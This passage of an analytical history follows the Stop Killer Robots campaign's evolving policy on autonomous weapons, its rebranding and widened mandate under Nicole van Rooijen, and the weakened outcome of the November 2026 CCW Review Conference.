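The campaign didn't set out in 2013 to ban the Phalanx, a ship's automatic missile-defence gun, although Goose's words about the loop would have banned it. Under the 2021 policy, the gun falls within the treaty but outside both prohibitions. Docherty thought a treaty was unlikely to restrict it because it shoots at munitions, works within tight limits and has a human override. But an override is weak protection if the crew misread the situation. In *Meaning-less human control*, Bode and Watts studied 28 air defence systems, all with human operators, and analysed failures such as the shooting down of an Iran Air airliner.

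Israel's Harpy circles over an area and dives into a radar when it detects the signal. Sari (2026) lists it with the Phalanx among systems that need no operator input during an engagement. At the campaign's launch, Noel Sharkey described a killer robot as a weapon that, once launched, finds a target and attacks with no further human involvement. The Harpy fits that description, so the ban the campaign sought in 2013 would probably have covered it. The 2021 policy would probably allow it under conditions, because its target profile describes a radar, even though the radar's crew may die. An operator could claim meaningful control when sending it over a known air-defence site for a short time, but not when letting it search a whole province for hours. If nobody can limit its area or duration, the treaty would ban it outright.

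The 2013 demand covered a sentry gun that fires at people, like South Korea's, only in automatic mode. The 2021 policy still bans that mode, and the ban now applies however closely a soldier supervises the gun. The campaign rejected the idea of using the gun only in a fenced zone with no civilians, arguing that such zones are unreliable in practice and make civilians responsible for staying out of the way. It cited the Mine Ban Treaty as a precedent, since the treaty also distinguishes weapons triggered by people from weapons triggered by vehicles.

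Under the 2013 definition, an officer who loaded a photograph into a drone that then found and killed the man in it could claim to have selected the target. The 2021 policy rules out such a drone regardless, because its target profile represents a person. The campaign also argued that face matching may fail more often for marginalised groups, and that whether someone is a lawful target depends on the circumstances at the moment of attack. Even a perfect match would not reveal if the man had surrendered since the officer loaded the photograph.

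### Is an accurate machine still an affront to dignity?

The last two cases depend on the moral claim that a machine wrongs the person it kills even if he is a lawful target and nobody else is hurt. Maya Brehm sets out this claim at length in Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019). She distinguishes the danger of targeting the wrong people from that of "targeting people wrongly". She argues that killing can be justified only if someone does it for a reason and understands what it means. A soldier who has a lawful target in his sights can still decide not to shoot. With a programmed profile, people make that choice in advance for anyone who matches it, so no one considers the particular person as a fellow human being, however good the sensors are.

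The main objection to the dignity argument is that ordinary war is no more respectful. A gun crew shells a trench without knowing who is in it, so the men who die there get no individual consideration either. It's also unclear why a victim should prefer to be killed by a human. And if Arkin's robots did spare civilians, a government that rejected them for the sake of dignity would be letting some people die so that others could be killed by humans instead of machines.

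Moyes's distinction is a partial reply. The gun crew's commander at least decided to strike that place at that time and can answer for the decision, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon may know neither the place nor the time. This shows that someone should be responsible for each killing, but not that the victim suffers an extra wrong. A commander who confines a sentry gun to one small field for ten minutes also seems about as responsible as the gun crew's commander. The dignity argument is therefore a good reason to demand human control, but a weaker reason to ban weapons that target people even when that control exists. The campaign's practical arguments about surrender, error and bias support such a ban more strongly.

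The argument looks better as a way to win public support. The campaign reported that people who opposed autonomous weapons in a global survey most often chose as their reason that machines should not be allowed to kill.

### From killer robots to digital dehumanisation

The campaign then extended the same idea beyond weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Digital Dehumanisation* defines digital dehumanisation as a process that reduces humans to data and uses the data for decisions or actions that harm them. A vision statement of November 2020 opposed autonomous killing in "warfare, policing, border control and other circumstances". *Digital Dehumanisation*, an article by Jones, the campaign's outreach manager, placed killer robots at the far end of a spectrum that also includes facial recognition and predictive policing.

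The protests of 2020 helped prompt the change. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2020* (2022), the campaign issued a statement in support of Black Lives Matter that June, admitted that it had failed to address racism in its own structures, and co-hosted a forum on race in October. At the campaign's global meeting in March 2021, the legal scholar Thompson Chengeta said that probably no one would be talking about race if a machine had killed George Floyd, though race would still have played a part. Stop Killer Robots' *Demanding the Future We Want* (2021) credits campaigners of colour with much of the new thinking.

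Mary Wareham said goodbye at the same meeting, after almost nine years as coordinator. Wareham explains in *Passing the Baton* that the pandemic had hastened her long-planned return from the United States to New Zealand. She stayed at Human Rights Watch. Article 36, which had devised the idea of meaningful human control, now guided the campaign's staff, with Moyes as coordinator. The campaign had published its treaty outline sixteen months earlier, under Wareham, so the new policy did not result from the handover.

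The campaign rebranded in October 2021, two months before the CCW's Review Conference. It shortened its name to Stop Killer Robots, opened a new website and took up the slogan "Less autonomy. More humanity." It said it wanted to make automated harm and digital dehumanisation accessible to the public, politicians and the media as it entered "a crucial campaigning period". *Stop Killer Robots*, by the design agency Fat Beehive, gives a more commercial account, describing the old brand as "dated", with a dystopian feel aimed only at young men such as gamers. The agency wanted to reach younger people of all kinds and studied brands they liked, including the oat-milk company Oatly.

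The first big test of the new message was Escape the Scan, a filter for Instagram and Facebook made with Amnesty International. Users moved in front of their phone's camera to try to avoid a killer robot's scan before time ran out, and could then sign a petition for new law. The campaign dates the launch to October, while Amnesty International (2021) announced it on 2 November. The petition gathered 17,000 signatures in four weeks and had passed 20,000 by the time of the annual report, a modest total for a worldwide appeal backed by Amnesty.

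The wider message gave people who worry about police cameras or biased algorithms a reason to care about a weapon that few had ever seen, which partly made up for the lack of victims. It also had a legal basis. Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* points out that the laws of war would never be the only law that applies to autonomous weapons, and often would not be the main one. A state could, for instance, use a sentry gun on a border in peacetime.

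The new message risked leaving the public unsure what the campaign wanted. Its website mentioned smart houses, targeted advertising and passport gates, none of which a weapons treaty would cover. The slogan "Less autonomy" also fit poorly with a policy that permitted a good deal of autonomy under human control. When Amnesty announced the filter, it still referred to a law to "ban autonomous weapons systems", which was no longer quite the demand. The campaign was offering diplomats a more exact proposal than in 2013 but giving the public a vaguer one. The early results don't show that this brought in many new allies, as membership grew from 174 organisations to 183, in the same number of countries.

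### Should it have kept the name?

The designers changed nearly everything except the words "killer robots". Wareham recalls that pundits derided the name from the start, and it did invite misunderstanding. On launch day Sharkey insisted that these were not self-willed "Terminator"-style robots, but AFP's *Rights group launches campaign to ban 'killer robots'* (2013) still called them "Terminator-style". People who picture a walking android may conclude that the danger is far off, but the Harpy, which looks like a small aircraft, already exists.

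The new policy added another problem, because a November 2021 guide for policy makers from the campaign defined killer robots as weapons that detect a target and apply force to it based on sensor data. That definition includes the Phalanx, which the campaign doesn't want to stop.

The case for the name is that people remember it and understand at once what the campaign opposes, unlike "lethal autonomous weapons systems", the term used in the CCW. Ridicule didn't keep officials away either. Wareham found serving military officers who had been waiting for such a campaign and asked where it had been. By 2021 the name had also received eight years of press coverage, and a new one would have had none just before an important conference. Keeping it was probably right, since the campaign could use more precise terms in its policy papers, where the difference between a Phalanx and a sentry gun matters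 most.

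## What van Rooijen inherited in 2025

Nicole van Rooijen kept the coalition's name and much else when she became executive director in January 2025. She had worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross for more than 15 years, as she recalls in Stop Killer Robots' *Real Stories*. Her postings included Afghanistan, Colombia, Gaza and Zimbabwe, and her last job there was head of protection for Asia and the Pacific. She had spent much of her career trying to get armed forces to obey existing laws, whereas Wareham, Moyes and Nash had all come to the issue of killer robots from earlier treaty campaigns.

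### The coalition she took over

Article 36 had guided the campaign's staff since Wareham left in March 2021. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Latest news*, the campaign advertised for an executive director in 2024, some time after a conference in Vienna that April. Van Rooijen's appointment gave the campaign a leader from outside its member organisations, and Stop Killer Robots' *Introducing our new Executive Director* announced "a new era".

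The coalition had grown from 183 member organisations in 2021 to more than 270 by the end of 2024. Its steering committee makes the main decisions. Five of the nine organisations on the first committee were still there in 2025: Human Rights Watch, ICRAC, Article 36, Mines Action Canada and PAX, formerly IKV Pax Christi. Pugwash, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, the Association for Aid and Relief Japan, and Jody Williams's Nobel Women's Initiative were no longer on it.

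Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* lists four newer members: Amnesty International, a Nigerian youth organisation, the Latin American network SEHLAC, and Protection, which works from Egypt and France. Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* lists twelve members, adding Norwegian People's Aid, Privacy International and the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International. On both lists, the committee includes groups based in Africa and Latin America, which the first committee lacked.

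The campaign still had no administration of its own. Mines Action Canada, a coalition member, had hosted it for several years, managing its money and staff contracts.

### Geneva, New York and Vienna

In Geneva, van Rooijen inherited talks in which diplomats could draft the contents of an agreement without having committed to conclude one. In November 2023, the CCW's parties had decided that their expert group should "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). The group's chair gathered the diplomats' work into a "rolling text", a draft that changed as the talks went on.

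The campaign had meanwhile gained a second forum in New York. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and another, Resolution 79/62, in December 2024. The assembly decides by vote, so no state has a veto, and it includes states that never joined the CCW. Its resolutions are not binding, but Resolution 79/62 led to consultations in New York in May 2025, four months after van Rooijen arrived, and 96 states attended.

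Austria had done the most to open up this route. It hosted the Vienna conference of April 2024, which the campaign described as the largest gathering on autonomous weapons outside the UN, and introduced the assembly's next resolution in 2025. Austria came closest to being the kind of sponsor for the campaign that Canada had been for the effort to ban landmines.

Van Rooijen also inherited a deadline. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC jointly urged states to conclude negotiations on a treaty by the end of 2026, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, a much easier target than concluding them.

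### What she kept

Under van Rooijen, the campaign still wanted a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons, and still sought it mainly through the CCW. In March 2025, its campaigners told the expert group that the rolling text lacked a ban on weapons that target people, one of the two prohibitions in the campaign's policy. The draft was therefore much weaker than the treaty the campaign wanted.

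The campaign nevertheless urged states to turn the draft into law. That September, Brazil read out a statement on behalf of 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Four more joined in November, making 46. Fourteen of the original 42 were EU members, including France and Germany. In 2020, Austria had been the only EU member to support the call for a ban, though part of the difference is that the states in 2025 were agreeing to something milder than a ban.

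In her introduction to the annual report, van Rooijen writes that "the majority of States" were ready to negotiate on the current text, but the figure of 46 is well under half of the CCW's parties. Her claim fits September 2026 better, when Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW.

The General Assembly's third resolution, 80/57, passed in December 2025 with 164 votes. In it, the assembly called on the CCW's parties to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations", so a state could vote for it without supporting a treaty, and certainly without wanting to move the talks to New York.

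The coalition kept growing in 2025, by 10 percent, to 301 organisations in 76 countries. Its staff included Elizabeth Minor, who became head of policy that August and had previously been an adviser at Article 36 and worked on the campaign for the nuclear weapons ban treaty.

### What changed

In August 2025 the campaign began operating as an independent association under Swiss law, with its secretariat in Geneva. The association had formally existed since 2023, but without money or staff. Between August and December it took in about 1.2 million Swiss francs, of which 720,939 came from donations, 477,813 from grants and 475 from services. It spent about 481,000 and finished the year with a surplus of 734,763.

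These accounts leave out the months when Mines Action Canada still held the money, so they don't give a full year's budget. The surplus may be money that funders paid in advance. Most of the funding came through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, an umbrella body through which other donors can give, so its name doesn't identify the original donors. The city and canton of Geneva are also donors.

The campaign also began to seek support from investors. With the fund manager Etica Funds, it launched a statement that investors could sign to support a treaty, and it presented the statement at a conference of faith-based and other ethical investors. Van Rooijen wanted to make financial institutions aware that they may be financing weapons that no treaty governs or even defines. The campaign said the response was encouraging, though signing a statement requires little of an investor.

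Van Rooijen's largest change was to widen the campaign's mandate to include AI-enabled targeting, decision-support systems (which advise people on whom or what to attack), and "the automation of harm by armed actors" generally. She explains this change by describing autonomous weapons as the end of "the pipeline of harm". In her account, the pipeline begins when someone collects personal data without informed consent. Companies or governments then misuse the data to control people, and eventually someone feeds it into an algorithm that can pick out targets.

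The war in Gaza is an example. In late 2025 the campaign published an interview about two Israeli systems reportedly used there, Lavender and Habsora. Lavender reportedly searches surveillance data on Gaza's residents for suspected militants. If the software marks a man based on his data, an officer can approve the attack and a pilot can kill him with an ordinary bomb, without using an autonomous weapon.

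The campaign's wider focus is mostly an extension of its 2021 message. Van Rooijen writes that its initial focus was "solely on autonomous weapons systems", but by 2021 it was already placing killer robots on a spectrum with facial recognition and predictive policing. The idea of meaningful human control also supports the wider focus, since an officer who approves Lavender's targeting suggestions without checking them isn't really in control.

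In 2021 the campaign used its wider message to win support for a treaty on weapons. It now also wants norms for systems the treaty would not cover, such as Lavender, which doesn't attack anything itself. Van Rooijen says the treaty remains the main goal and that norms in these other areas can build pressure for it. Working on them could also take a small staff's time away from the treaty.

The wider mandate is attractive because campaigners can now point to victims. But a person approved the attacks that killed them, so their deaths are evidence for stricter supervision of software and only indirectly for a ban on weapons that act without a person. A government opposed to a treaty could answer that existing law already requires officers to check their targets.

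### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference, due in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, was the best chance to meet the Secretary-General's deadline, at least in its easier form, but the prospects looked poor. A year earlier the CCW had struggled to find anyone willing to preside, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025), and the Eastern European states had given up their right to nominate a president. The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni eventually took the chair.

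The campaign stuck to the strategy it had followed since 2013. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked states to support a mandate to negotiate a new CCW protocol and said they would have a procedural option if consensus failed. In October, 50 states including France, Germany and Italy called for a strict mandate. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting, describes the Irish-led plan for experts to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol the same year. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), the leading advocates at the conference of a binding treaty within a year were Brazil, Mexico, Panama, New Zealand and three European states, Ireland, Austria and Belgium.

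On the first day, Russia objected to the agenda. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, and delegates met informally to get around its veto, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, citing Politico and NPR. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. By the middle of the week, the campaign counted a large majority on its side (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

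The text got weaker anyway. The fullest account is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, but what he records is mostly the wording on the screen:

| Stage | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; either a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
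| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate" by consensus an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" by consensus an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

"Consider and formulate" came from the expert group's 2023 mandate, so the parties would have made almost no progress by adopting that wording. The last change replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate", because Russia reportedly would not accept "negotiate" in any form. Under the final decision, the experts will report back in 2028, and their instrument may be binding or optional.

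Treaty supporters gave way because they feared ending up with nothing. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, had said on the last day that "we cannot leave the table with empty hands", according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Some were also less committed than they had appeared. France asked for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany for an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol, although both had joined the October call for a strict mandate. The campaign's count of 98 measured how many states wanted binding rules in principle, not how many would hold out for them in late-night negotiations.

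### The objectors' reasons

The United States largely favours letting each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law. It has also pointed to possible benefits of autonomous weapons, such as precision, as Cyprus Mail's *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) noted after the previous Review Conference. The same report named Russia, India and the United States among the states that doubted the need for a new treaty. Britain, which has long argued that existing law is enough, did not join the October call either.

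Russia's own reasons in 2026 are harder to establish. The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized the delegation to agree to negotiations of any kind. That explains why the delegates could not agree, but not why Moscow withheld authorization. Activists offer the simpler explanation that Russia and the United States want to be free to develop the weapons. This is plausible, since both are leading developers, but it comes from their opponents.

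The argument from precision is close to Ronald Arkin's. The campaign's policy partly allows for it, because the treaty would regulate most weapons aimed at objects rather than ban them. It is therefore a reason to bargain over what a treaty prohibits, but a weak reason to refuse to negotiate one. A weakness of national controls is that rivals can't easily check them, so one country's restraint does little to reassure another.

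### Half full or half empty?

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The Swiss foreign ministry was more positive, welcoming "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" in a statement that Ziegler (2026) reproduces in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Switzerland had chaired the conference, so it had some interest in a good result.

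This reading has some merit. Since 2023 the experts had worked only on elements of an instrument, and now they have to draft the instrument itself and report back by a set date. But they must still agree by consensus, and any state that objected to the word "negotiate" in 2026 can object to "binding" in 2028. The parties also missed both versions of the Secretary-General's deadline, since they neither concluded treaty negotiations nor launched them.

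The campaign called the result a "watered-down mandate". Van Rooijen said that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk". She also spoke of autonomous weapons technology "including AI in the targeting cycle", which reflects the mandate she had widened the year before. Human Rights Watch found the outcome "disappointing", according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Van Rooijen's former employer, the ICRC (2026), regretted that the parties had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

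Other groups went further and told states to negotiate outside the CCW. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that works on the risks of AI, urged them to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard" (Future of Life Institute, *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*, 2026). Løvold also concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to look elsewhere. Three days after the conference, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, took the case for human control to the UN Security Council (ICRC, 2026), though Russia and the United States both have a veto there too.

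The General Assembly is the obvious alternative to the CCW. A treaty negotiated there could include the ban on weapons that target people. But this time states would have to vote for negotiations, not just more work in Geneva. France and Germany, which wanted something weaker than a binding protocol even in the CCW, might not agree, and the states that blocked the word "negotiate" could stay away.
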